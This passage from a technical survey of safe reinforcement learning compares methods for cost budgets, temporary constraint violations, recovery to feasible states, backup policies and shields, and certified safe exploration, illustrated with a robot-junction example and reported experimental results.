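The division by γ expresses the remaining budget in terms of the current step. Later costs weigh less, so the same remainder pays for more of them. At the junction, the remaining budget develops like this:

| | At the junction | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining from a budget of 4 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 2.27 | 1.34 | 0.36 |
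| Remaining from a budget of 2 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.06 | −0.99 | −2.10 |
| Cost of finishing the crossing | 3.71 | 2.85 | 1.95 | 1.00 | 0 |

The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least 0, and −n, for some large n, at every step once z is negative. Costs are never negative, so a run that has gone over its budget can't recover. Sootla and colleagues prove that, as n increases, the problem approaches one in which the limit holds with probability one, but any finite n only approximates this.

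The remaining budget matters most when a robot is partway across and the costs are uncertain. Suppose the budget is 4, but the wheels sometimes slip on the first step, which then costs 3 instead of 1. Without a slip, the robot has 3.16 left and needs 2.85, so it should go on. After a slip, it has 1.05 left and should turn back.

Knowing the remaining budget can also help under a limit on average cost. A second paper by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), describes a robot that must pass through a hazardous area to reach its goal. It can take either of two paths within its budget, but the paths intersect, and switching paths there can exceed the limit. At the intersection, the robot therefore needs to know which path it took to get there.

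Sauté RL changes only the environment, so it works with any standard learning algorithm. It can also train one policy for many budgets by starting each run with a different z. Its drawback on a penalised route is that the modified reward gives the robot no reason to leave the rough floor once it has exceeded its budget. Even if the safe area is one step away, the robot receives −n at every later step whether it takes that step or stays where it is.

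In *RBGA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train robot hands with the help of a guide policy learned from earlier data. Early in a run, the guide and the new policy each propose an action, and a critic estimates the future cost of both. The robot takes the guide's action if its estimated cost fits the remaining budget and isn't much higher than the new policy's. Otherwise it takes the new policy's action, if that fits. If neither fits, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost, so a robot that has already exceeded its budget still tries to limit further harm. Yu and colleagues prove that, when the chosen action fits the budget, the cost so far plus the expected future cost exceeds the limit by at most the critic's error.

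### Strict first or loose first

A designer can also change the budget during training, but researchers disagree about the direction.

*Simmer*, a method by Sootla and colleagues, starts with a strict budget and loosens it. They based it on their observation that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost. They suspect that an agent under a strict limit quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. One version uses a controller to adjust the budget. Another uses Q-learning to lower, keep or raise it, depending on how far the latest cost is from the limit. They report that Simmer can make training safer under both kinds of limit, and can also stabilise training and improve performance when the limit applies to the average.

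Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, start training with a loose cost limit, because a strict limit early on can trap the policy in a poor route. Their method, *ESB-CPO*, relaxes the limit that CPO applies to each policy update. It allows an update extra cost if the update makes the policy less likely to take actions in states where the run has already gone over budget. The extra allowance is proportional to α/(1 − α), where α falls from just below 1 to 0 during training. This factor is 9 when α is 0.9, 1 when α is 0.5 and 0 at the end. They report higher rewards than the baselines under the same final limits on two sets of robot tasks.

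*SMPO*, the method Zhang and Guo (2025) present in *Safety Modulation*, also starts with a loose cost limit, which falls from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million training steps. Zhang and Guo start loose because the cost critic is inaccurate at first and could penalise too much, and because the agent needs to explore before it gives priority to safety. The method multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the predicted total cost of the run. With their settings and a limit of 25, the weight is close to 1 for most costs below the limit, 0.67 at a cost of 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26.

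In six navigation tasks, SMPO kept costs close to the limit and earned more than two other methods with similar costs. Zhang and Guo also trained it with a fixed limit of 25. In an easier task, this mainly reduced reward early in training. In a harder one with more hazards, reward was significantly lower and varied more. This is direct evidence for a loose start, although it comes from three repeats per task. (The weighting also assumes that rewards are positive. Over budget, a reward of −1 with a weight of −2 becomes a bonus of 2.)

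Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, object that a fixed schedule depends on expert knowledge. Their method starts with a large budget and alternates between maximising reward within the current budget and minimising cost without losing that reward. If the cost settles above the intended limit, the method lowers the budget and continues. At the junction with a starting budget of 4, the robot would first learn to cross every time. It can't reduce the cost of 3.71 without losing reward, so the method would lower the budget in stages towards the target. Ma and colleagues report higher rewards than the baselines under the same final budget, in navigation and in walking with a simulated four-legged robot.

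Part of the disagreement is about aims. Simmer is meant to reduce violations during training, while Ma and colleagues say they require the policy to meet the limit only once training has converged. Of the two kinds of "temporary" harm, Simmer is designed to reduce the kind that ends with training, and the loose schedules allow more of it to get a better final policy. But aims don't explain the whole disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues also want fewer violations in training and still start loose. Their reference budget begins at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit, because enforcing the final limit at once makes the multiplier jump and overshoot. Their reported reductions are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the schedule contributes.

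The other likely explanation is that some starting budgets allow the best route and others don't. Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task at every budget on its schedule. At the junction it always can, by taking A. But if the limit applies to every run and rises from 1 to 4, the robot is not allowed to cross until the budget reaches 3.71. By then it has settled on A and has no experience of the safe area. A schedule that falls from 8 to 4 allows the crossing throughout. If the limit applies to the average instead, a strict start does less damage, since even a budget of 0.5 allows crossings in 13% of runs. This explanation also fits the pen-turning hand, which stopped moving under a strict limit.

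A direct comparison of both directions on a task with a penalised route would help to settle this, but existing comparisons, such as Zhang and Guo's, don't necessarily include Simmer; theirs does not. Until such a comparison exists, a loose start seems the better choice in a simulator, where violations in training do no harm. On a real robot, a strict start makes sense only if the first budget is already large enough to allow the crossing.

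### Why total cost hides duration

Under a cost budget, eight separate one-step violations count much the same as one violation lasting eight steps. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that the long violation is usually more harmful and teaches the agent less about where the unsafe area begins. They propose a measure called *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC).

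To calculate it, they find the longest unbroken chain of steps with a cost in each run and divide it by the length of the run. They take the highest of these values in each batch of runs D, and then average over the batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

Here τ is a run, d_τ^max is its longest chain and l_τ is its length. In a 50-step run, a four-step crossing scores 0.08, while four separate violations score 0.02. Eckel and colleagues calculate the measure separately for each third of training and average only the worst 10% of batches.

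They compared five algorithms, with three repeats each. In Circle2D-3, an agent starts to the right of a circular area where every step has a cost of 1. The best position it can reach safely is in a corridor on the left. The cost limit is 5. In PointCircle, a standard robot task, the limit is 25. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag are standard algorithms with a Lagrange multiplier:

| Task | Algorithm | Cost per training step | Final cost per run | EMCC in each third of training |
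|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D-3 | CPO | 0.11 | 8.3 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 |
| Circle2D-3 | WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
| Circle2D-3 | TRPO-Lag | 0.21 | 9.0 | 0.42, 0.19, 0.19 |
| PointCircle | TRPO-Lag | 0.17 | 75 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| PointCircle | SAC-Lag | 0.33 | 182 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |

In Circle2D-3, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost per training step, and WCSAC had a far lower final cost. But WCSAC's longest violations lasted much longer, so by EMCC, CPO's exploration was safer. In PointCircle, SAC-Lag had about twice TRPO-Lag's training cost and more than twice its final cost, but SAC-Lag's longest violations were shorter.

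In Circle2D-3, the agent trained with TRPO-Lag went straight through the circle to the corridor. This short crossing gave a return of −4.4, while Eckel and colleagues put the best return within the limit at between −11 and −12. However, about nine of the agent's 50 steps incurred a cost, and this rate of 0.18 was almost twice the budget. A low EMCC therefore doesn't show that a policy is within its limit, and Eckel and colleagues recommend reading it together with total cost.

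EMCC also depends on batch size. CPO and TRPO-Lag collected 10 or 20 runs per batch, while WCSAC and SAC-Lag collected one. The highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value, so the measure is biased against CPO and TRPO-Lag. This bias makes CPO's lower score in Circle2D-3 more convincing and TRPO-Lag's higher score in PointCircle less convincing.

For a penalised route, the measure distinguishes a short crossing from a long stay, which total cost can't do if the long stay is rare. But it doesn't account for where the chain leads. A robot that steps onto the rough floor and off again every other step throughout a 50-step run scores 0.02, a quarter of the score for a robot that crosses once and stays in the safe area.

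## Getting back to safety when violations are unavoidable

A cost budget is useful only if some policy can stay within it. If violations are forbidden altogether and the robot starts a run on the rough floor, or is moving too fast to stop before reaching it, every policy exceeds the limit. The designer then has to decide which violations the robot should accept on its way back to safety.

### Safe now and safe for good

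The *safe set* contains every state in which the agent currently violates no constraint. The feasible set is smaller because it excludes safe states from which a violation is unavoidable.

Suppose a cart on a straight track has to stay within 5 metres of the centre, and its motor can change its speed by at most 0.5 metres per second each second. A cart moving outwards at v metres per second needs v² metres to stop. If it is 1 metre from the centre and moving outwards at 2 metres per second, it can stop exactly at the limit, so its state is feasible. If it is 2 metres from the centre at the same speed, it is still in the safe set, but it can't stop before the 6-metre mark. With the motor pushing it towards the centre as hard as possible throughout, it crosses the limit after two seconds and returns four seconds later, moving inwards slowly enough to stay within bounds from then on.

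Those four seconds are a temporary violation that leads to lasting safety, and the cart cannot avoid a violation. At the junction, however, the robot can always take version A, so the junction is in the feasible set even if the rough floor counts as a violation.

Each policy also has its own feasible set, the states from which it never commits a violation. A cart that brakes at half strength needs 2v² metres to stop, so its feasible set is smaller than the largest possible one. A learner can easily confuse the two, because its data come from its own policy.

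### Two routes out of trouble

Suppose a robot outside the feasible set can choose between two routes. Route 1 has a violation of size 2 on each of the first three steps and none afterwards. Route 2 has a violation of size 1 at every step for ever. Two natural ways of comparing them are the worst single violation and the discounted sum:

| Measure | Route 1 | Route 2 | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
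| Worst violation | 2 | 1 | Route 2 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | Route 2 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.7 | 4.4 | 3.3 | Route 2 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 5.4 | 10 | Route 1 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 5.9 | 100 | Route 1 |

The sums are 2(1 − γ³)/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), so route 1 is better when γ³ is above 0.5, which means a discount factor above about 0.794. More generally, k steps with a violation of H are better than a violation of h for ever when

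$$\gamma^k > 1 - \frac{h}{H}$$

The threshold rises to 0.977 if route 1 takes 30 steps instead of 3, and to 0.983 if its violations have size 20 instead of 2.

Neither measure is right for every problem. If the violations are degrees of overheating, three hot steps are probably better than permanent mild overheating. If a violation of 2 means hitting a person and a violation of 1 means driving slightly too fast, the robot should take route 2. The discounted sum is suitable only if the sizes of the violations reflect how much harm they do.

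### Minimising the worst violation

RCRL, the method that Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses the worst violation. If h(s) is the size of the violation in state s, and is zero or negative in safe states, the safety value of a policy is

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t}\, h(s_t), \qquad V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\, V_h^{\pi}(s')\big\}$$

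The second equation lets a critic learn this value from single steps, the same way it would learn a return. A state is in the policy's feasible set if its safety value is at most 0. From feasible starting states, RCRL maximises return while keeping the safety value at or below 0. From other starting states, it minimises the safety value and ignores reward.

Yu and colleagues chose this measure because an average can be acceptable even when a collision occurs. A car has to keep its distance at every moment, and a large gap now doesn't make up for a crash later. The measure differs from a sum only outside the feasible set. Inside it, the two work equally well because both are zero exactly when no violation ever occurs.

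There, a robot that minimises the worst violation takes route 2 and never returns to safety. It can also stay in violation even when returning would add no penalty. The cart that can't stop before 6 metres has a worst violation of 1 metre whether it then drives back to the centre or stays at the 6-metre mark forever.

In *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem on the same kind of system, scoring every violation as 1 regardless of size. The RCRL agent started in a state that was safe but not feasible, and it failed to enter the feasible set. They also point out that the worst violation gives a learner little guidance. An agent that reduces its violations from 1, 2, 1, 1 to 1, 2, 0, 0 gets no credit for the improvement, because its safety value at the start is still 2.

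### Minimising the sum: RESPO

Ganai and colleagues' own method, RESPO (reachability estimation for safe policy optimisation), uses the discounted sum of violations instead. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[V^{\pi}(s)\,\big(1-\phi^*(s)\big) - V_c^{\pi}(s)\,\phi^*(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(s) = 0 \;\text{ with probability } 1-\phi^*(s)$$

Here V is the expected return, V_c is the expected discounted sum of violations, and s is a starting state. φ*(s) is the probability that the safest policy commits a violation at some point after starting from s. If nothing is random, φ* is 0 inside the feasible set and 1 outside it. The agent then maximises return without any violation when it can, and otherwise minimises the discounted sum of its violations. If outcomes are random, φ* can also lie between 0 and 1, and the objective mixes the two aims accordingly.

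RESPO accepts temporary violations only when there is no way to avoid them. At the junction, φ* is 0 because version A is available, so a RESPO agent would take A and never cross the rough floor, however much reward lay beyond it.

If A were closed, the robot would have to choose between the rough floor and version B, which is certain to fail eventually. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a failure counted as 50 times worse than a step on the rough floor, the expected costs are 3.7 for crossing and 8.4 for B, so the robot would cross. But if the cost signal were 1 for any violation, B's expected cost would be only 0.17 and the robot would take B. Many simulated tasks use such a signal, so a designer has to check whether the signal distinguishes brief, minor harm from a serious failure.

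### Estimating whether a violation is avoidable

The agent doesn't know φ* and has to learn it. Ganai and colleagues call the learned function a *reachability estimate*. For a given policy, the probability of a future violation is 1 in a violating state, and in any other state it is the average probability over the possible next states. RESPO trains its estimate p towards

$$p(s) \leftarrow \max\big\{\mathbb{1}[s \text{ is in violation}],\; \gamma\,p(s')\big\}$$

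The discount factor γ ensures the estimate converges, but it also makes distant violations look less likely. With a factor of 0.99, a state that is certain to lead to a violation after 100 steps gets an estimate of 0.37 instead of 1. Version B is certain to fail eventually, but its estimate would settle at about 0.5.

The agent then minimises

$$\big(-V^{\pi} + \lambda V_c^{\pi}\big)\,(1-p) + V_c^{\pi}\,p$$

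where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. If λ is 10 and p is 0.2, return has a weight of 0.8 and violations have a weight of 8.2. If p is 1, return has no weight at all.

An agent in training causes many violations that a better policy would avoid, so the method has to learn how likely the safest policy is to cause a violation while collecting data with a less safe policy. Ganai and colleagues do this by training each part of the learner at a different speed. The critics learn fastest, followed by the policy, the reachability estimate and finally the multiplier. The estimate therefore changes only after the policy has had time to become safer.

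This procedure provably converges to a locally optimal policy if the problem has finitely many states and actions, the learning rates shrink at suitably different speeds, and the learned functions are smooth enough. The proof also requires that a single policy can avoid violations from every feasible starting state.

### When the agent is certain to return

Ganai and colleagues prove a separate result about recovery for cases where nothing is random, the run never ends, and some policy can reach its feasible set from the present state in a finite number of steps. In these cases, for any discount factor close enough to 1, RESPO's optimal policy also enters its feasible set in finite time, with the smallest possible discounted sum of violations.

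The proof compares the most that returning can cost with the least that staying outside can cost. If returning takes m steps, and violations have sizes between H_min and H_max, returning is better whenever

$$H_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{m}}{1-\gamma} \;<\; H_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^{w}}{1-\gamma^{w}}$$

Here w is the longest gap between two violations for an agent that never returns. As γ approaches 1, the left side approaches m times H_max, while the right side grows without limit, so the inequality eventually holds. For the two routes, it guarantees route 1 at discount factors above about 0.835, somewhat stricter than the true threshold of 0.794.

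How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends mainly on how rare the lasting violations are. Suppose route 2 has a violation of 1 only on every fiftieth step, starting now. At a discount factor of 0.99, which Ganai and colleagues used in their experiments, the discounted sum of violations is 2.5 for route 2 and 5.9 for route 1. The agent therefore takes route 2 and never becomes permanently safe. Route 1 has the lower sum only when the discount factor is above about 0.9963.

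The proof also requires that there be a longest gap between violations. There is one when the number of states is finite and the policy is fixed, because the agent's path must eventually repeat. With continuous positions and speeds, violations could in principle become rarer and rarer without ever stopping, so the proof would need an extra assumption.

A discount factor close to 1 also makes the agent accept very severe violations if they are brief. Above about 0.9997, for example, the agent prefers three steps with a violation of 1,000 each to a permanent violation of 1. The average-reward criterion has the same weakness. One remedy is to put severe violations under a separate constraint that takes priority over the rest.

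### What the experiments show

Ganai and colleagues tested such a priority with two simulated drones that had to fly through a narrow tunnel. The most important constraint was to avoid the walls, followed by staying at least 0.5 metres apart, and then by a softer requirement to stay within 0.8 metres of each other to communicate. With RESPO, the drones briefly came closer than 0.5 metres so that one could pass, and later drifted more than 0.8 metres apart while the other went through. They reached their goals without touching a wall. The three competing methods gave the constraints equal priority, and their drones hit the wall.

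The main comparison covered six simulated tasks, with five repeats of 9 million steps for each algorithm:

- **HalfCheetah, with a limit on how far back the robot may go.** RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the constrained methods.
- **PointButton, where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles.** RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations.
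- **DroneCircle, where random noise disturbs a drone's flight.** A standard Lagrangian method earned the most reward among the constrained methods, but with much higher costs than RESPO, whose violations fell almost to zero.

Some of the competing methods had cost budgets above zero, which allowed more violations than RESPO's, so Ganai and colleagues' tests of RESPO's individual components are more informative. When they kept the reachability estimate but replaced the discounted sum with the worst violation, rewards were fairly high but costs were very large. When they kept the sum but used an ordinary Lagrangian method with a budget of zero, there were few violations and almost no reward. Both components therefore seem necessary.

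There is much less evidence that agents return to the feasible set. It consists of example paths in a system with two state variables, where RESPO's agent entered the feasible set and RCRL's did not. Ganai and colleagues don't report how often agents returned in the larger tasks. They also leave limiting violations during training to future work.

### Backup policies that act before a violation

RCRL and RESPO train one policy to handle both reward and recovery. Another approach is to keep a separate backup policy, as Hans and colleagues proposed for their gas turbine. Several methods from 2026 develop this idea, but most intervene before a violation and don't plan a route through one.

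Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, present a *shield*, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it. The designer supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system for ever. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, learns how the system moves. For each action the agent proposes, the shield does the following:

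1. It predicts the state after that action, followed by up to N steps under the backup controller.
2. It surrounds each predicted state with a region that should contain the true state with high probability.
3. It allows the action only if all these regions lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the backup controller's own region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

The recovery path therefore can't include any violation. If the rough floor is forbidden, the shield blocks the first step onto it, even when the safe area is one step further. The guarantee also requires the system to start inside the backup controller's region, so it doesn't cover a robot that is already in an unsafe state.

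The designer sets a tolerated risk for each step, and these risks add up. With a tolerance of one in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only 90%. The shielded agent did better than that in the experiments. By the end of training, it had no violations in any of the ten tasks, each repeated five times, but it gave up reward in some of them. In a task where a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, its return was 31, compared with 171 for a Lagrangian method that was safe only 81% of the time. A shield that already knew the exact dynamics earned 65 without violations, so safety alone doesn't explain the low return.

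In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns both a policy that maximises reward and a backup policy that minimises the chance of ever violating the safety rule. An action goes ahead only if the estimated risk of a later violation, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards, is below a threshold.

The backup policy uses *eventual discounting*, which assigns a violation the same cost whenever it happens. Suppose one policy is certain to fail after 60 steps and another has a 5% chance of failing immediately and is safe otherwise. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.95, their expected costs are 0.046 and 0.05, so the policy that is certain to fail looks slightly better. With eventual discounting, the costs are 1 and 0.05. RESPO's reachability estimate understates distant and rare failures, and eventual discounting avoids this error.

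In RECREG, a violation is final by definition, because nothing that happens later can undo a forbidden sequence of events. The backup policy can therefore recover only from states that are still safe. But the designer can choose any safety rule that a *finite automaton* (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) can check. For the junction, the rule could be that the robot must never spend five steps in a row on the rough floor. The automaton would count the steps, so the robot could make the four-step crossing but not stay on the rough floor. Goodall and Belardinelli don't test such a rule, but it fits their definition.

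The strength of their guarantee depends on what the agent knows. If it knows the exact transition probabilities, it is safe from the start of training, provided the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. If it has to estimate them, the guarantee is statistical. If it has no model of the environment, the theory guarantees that it converges but not that it is safe from the start.

### Learning from another policy's recoveries

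*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) separates mild violations from severe ones. The designer defines a cautious region around the robot's upright pose. When the robot leaves this region, a recovery policy takes over and tries to bring it back. Only a fall ends the run, so the robot may pass through states outside the region while it recovers. If the region is the constraint, this is a temporary violation.

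This creates a learning problem, because part of each run comes from another policy. The basic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. It assumes that the agent chose all the actions itself. SafeExplorer therefore changes the probabilities only of actions taken inside the region, but still counts what happened during recovery as part of their results:

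$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\, r(\tau)\Big]$$

Here R is the region and r(τ) is the return of the whole run. The value of an action that leads out of the region therefore depends on how the recovery turns out. During recovery, the robot receives no reward. If it gets back after k steps, the state where it left the region is worth γᵏ times the value of the state where it returns. With a discount factor of 0.95, a four-step recovery to a state worth 20 is worth 16.3, so a short, successful recovery lowers the value only a little. A fall adds a single penalty. If 8.7% of such departures end in a fall on the fourth step, with a penalty of 50, the average value drops to 11.1.

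On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the failure rate on HalfCheetah. Daneshmand and colleagues attribute this partly to a strong penalty on large control movements, which kept the recovery policy from correcting forcefully enough to reach safety.

Compared with ordinary PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 on HalfCheetah, 43 on Ant and 21 on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. It matched or exceeded PPO's final reward. On Ant, it reached the chosen success level in all ten repeats, while none of the five competing methods reached it in any. These results depend on already having a recovery policy, and all the tests were in simulation.

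### When the backup policy is weak

A backup policy usually returns the agent to where it was safe before. The controller behind the Gaussian-process shield returns the agent to the controller's own region, and SafeExplorer's recovery policy returns the robot to its upright pose. Neither searches for a better safe area beyond a penalised stretch. At the junction, such a policy would make the robot retreat even if one more step would take it across. RECREG's learned backup policy could go forward, because it minimises the risk of violation from wherever the agent is, but only if it has learned that the area beyond is safe.

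The effect of a weak backup policy depends on whether the method checks the policy first. The Gaussian-process shield checks its backup policy, so a weak one makes the shield restrictive. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward, the backup controller could certify only a small region around a standing position, so the shield overrode the agent's action at every step. The robot never fell, but its return of 1,000 was exactly the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, so it received no reward for moving forward.

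SafeExplorer doesn't check whether a recovery will succeed, so a weak recovery policy leads to falls. To compensate, the agent also learns to imitate the recovery policy's actions, but only from successful recoveries, because imitating every recovery would also teach it the actions that led to falls. Imitation added about 2,500 to the reward on Ant and 1,000 on the Go1, but slightly reduced it on HalfCheetah, where the recovery policy was already reliable.

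An agent with a backup may also never learn to be safe without it. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the policy protected by their Gaussian-process shield was still unsafe at the end of training and that only the shield prevented violations. Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery policy remains active after training. If a designer removes the backup to save computing time, the safety figures measured with it no longer apply.

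### When the estimated feasible set is wrong

If the estimated feasible set is too small, the agent treats some safe states as if violations were unavoidable from them. Yu and colleagues saw this with a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. One competing method used a *control barrier function*, a formula that limits how quickly the system may approach a boundary. With the chosen settings, it classed every state with noticeable vertical speed as unsafe, so the quadrotor flew only horizontally. Another method used a hand-designed safety index and learned the feasible set incorrectly, and its quadrotor flew above the upper limit. RCRL learned its set from data, had no violations at the end of training and followed the circle closely where the limits allowed it. It had more violations early in training because it explored the edge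 of the feasible set instead of staying well inside.

RESPO is sensitive to how fast it learns its reachability estimate. When Ganai and colleagues made this learning ten times faster or slower, reward fell by about half. A hundredfold change in either direction reduced it to almost zero. Violations stayed low, so the agents had become too cautious.

If the feasibility estimate learns too fast, it describes the agent's current policy instead of the safest one. An untrained agent commits violations from almost everywhere, so nearly every state looks infeasible and reward counts for little. If the estimate learns too slowly, states that really are infeasible still count as feasible. The agent can't meet the zero-violation constraint there, so the multiplier keeps rising. Because RESPO uses one multiplier for all states, the agent also becomes more cautious in states where it could have been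 safe and earned reward.

Errors in a learned model have a more direct effect. The agent with the Gaussian-process shield committed some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data to estimate uncertainty accurately. During that period, the shield could allow an action from which the backup controller could not recover. More data corrected the model, but the agent had to collect some of that data while the shield was still unreliable.

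## Exploring when no violation is allowed during training

Some methods try to rule out violations from the first training step. They start from something the designer already knows to be safe, and the agent may try only what it can show to be safe enough. RESPO limits violations only in the finished policy. Ruling them out during training as well makes sense when a violation there does real damage, for instance to a physical robot.

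A violation can mean becoming unable to return to the starting state, entering a forbidden state or exceeding a limit on expected cost. Whether an agent can take a penalised route depends largely on which of these the designer forbids.

### Exploring only where a return is likely

Many exploration methods are proven to learn efficiently, but the proofs usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called *ergodicity*. A robot stuck in a crater can't do this. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as preserving the agent's ability to return.

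Suppose an operator may recall the robot at any moment. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, after the recall, some return policy brings the robot home with a probability of at least δ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{the robot gets home from } s_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta$$

Here π_o is the exploration policy, π_r is the return policy, and s_T is the state when the agent is recalled, which happens with probability 1 − γ at each step. The belief β assigns a probability to each way the environment might work.

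The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states isn't enough. If a step breaks the robot 1% of the time, as on version B, a policy that takes it once leaves a 99% chance of getting home, but taking it 100 times leaves 37%. The definition also requires a single return policy that works in all the environments the agent considers possible. If only one of two paths back works and the agent doesn't know which, knowing that a way home exists doesn't help.

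Moldovan and Abbeel prove that finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They impose a stricter condition that a computer can check in two steps:

1. Find the best return policy, and with it a lower bound on the chance of getting home from each state.
2. Find the exploration policy with the highest reward, including a bonus for unknown states, among those that keep the average of these bounds at the moment of recall at or above δ.

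The second step is a CMDP. The agent repeats both steps after every move and treats its current position as home, so δ limits the risk of each new plan, not the risk of the whole exploration.

One of their grid experiments shows how the lower bound works. Each square has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can go down any drop but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. There is much more to discover to the east, but the way back from there crosses a square the robot hasn't seen. One of that square's five possible heights would block the robot's return, so the true chance of getting back is 80%.

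The height of the unseen square never changes, so if it blocks the robot's first attempt to enter, it blocks every later one. An agent that plans with average dynamics misses this. It treats each attempt as a new 80% chance of success, so a robot that can keep trying seems certain to get home eventually. The lower bound corrects for this by subtracting 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 for each expected attempt. Under the average model, the robot needs 1.25 attempts on average, so the total correction is 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home is 60%. This estimate is cautious, since it puts the risk of getting stuck at 40% when the actual risk is 20%.

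With δ at 1, the strictest setting, the robot never moves east, although the exploration bonuses there are much higher. It avoids a one-in-five risk but leaves the whole eastern area unexplored. The robot does move east when δ is lower.

Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps, using real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so craters could trap it. They measured how much uncertainty about the terrain each setting removed:

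| Safety level δ | Uncertainty removed (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 on the average dynamics did no better than no constraint, and a level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. The results suggest that some caution can help exploration even when the only aim is to learn more, but they come from a single area, and few operators would accept a level of 0.70 for a real rover.

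This kind of safety depends on whether the robot can return, not on the size of the penalties. If the robot at the junction can also return from the safe area, crossing the rough floor meets a δ of 1 however large the penalties are. But if the fourth step is a drop that the robot can't climb back up, it can get home only if the recall comes before that step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the probability of this is 19%, so any δ above 0.19 forbids the crossing, even though nothing can go wrong in the safe area.

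### Growing a certified safe set

A stricter rule forbids certain states altogether. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) assigns each state a safety value g and requires the agent to stay in states where g is at least a threshold h. The agent doesn't know these values beforehand and can measure only the value of its current state, with some noise.

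This would be hopeless without further assumptions, because the agent couldn't justify even its first step. Wachi and Sui assume that the agent starts among states known to be safe, and that the safety value changes by at most L per unit of distance. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into a range of likely values for each state. If l(s′) is the lower end of that range for a certified state s′, and d is the distance between two states, the agent can certify a new state s when

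$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$$

The agent must also be able to reach the new state in one step from the certified set and get back through certified states. It first expands the certified set and then looks for the policy with the highest reward inside it.

Suppose h is 0 and L is 0.5 per metre. If the agent is confident that the safety value at its position is at least 1, it can certify everything within 2 metres. If it moves forward and the guaranteed value there is 0.4, it can certify another 0.8 metres. The certified set grows by smaller amounts as the safety value approaches the limit.

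Now suppose that the rough floor has a safety value of −1 and the area beyond it has a value of 5. The agent can certify a point beyond the floor from this side only if the guaranteed value stays above 0 over the whole distance, including on the rough floor. Because the floor's value is −1, the agent never certifies the far side, however long it explores.

Better sensors solve only part of this problem. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) drops the assumption that safety changes gradually, because a pedestrian can make one spot on a road far more dangerous than the next. Its agent observes the features of places within its sensor range and learns which features indicate danger. Such an agent could recognise from the corridor that the area beyond the rough floor is safe, but it still couldn't go there, because every state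 on the way must be safe too.

Wachi and colleagues also found that their agent often got stuck in places with little reward, because it was optimistic about reward but could move only within the certified set. They therefore make it focus on expanding the set when the most promising next state isn't yet certified. This helps when the agent lacks data about a safe path, but not when the only path is forbidden. At the junction, the robot would take version A. By the standard of these methods, that is the best possible result, because their guarantees of near-optimal reward compare the agent only with policies that never enter a forbidden state.

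### Disconnected safe regions and GoSafe

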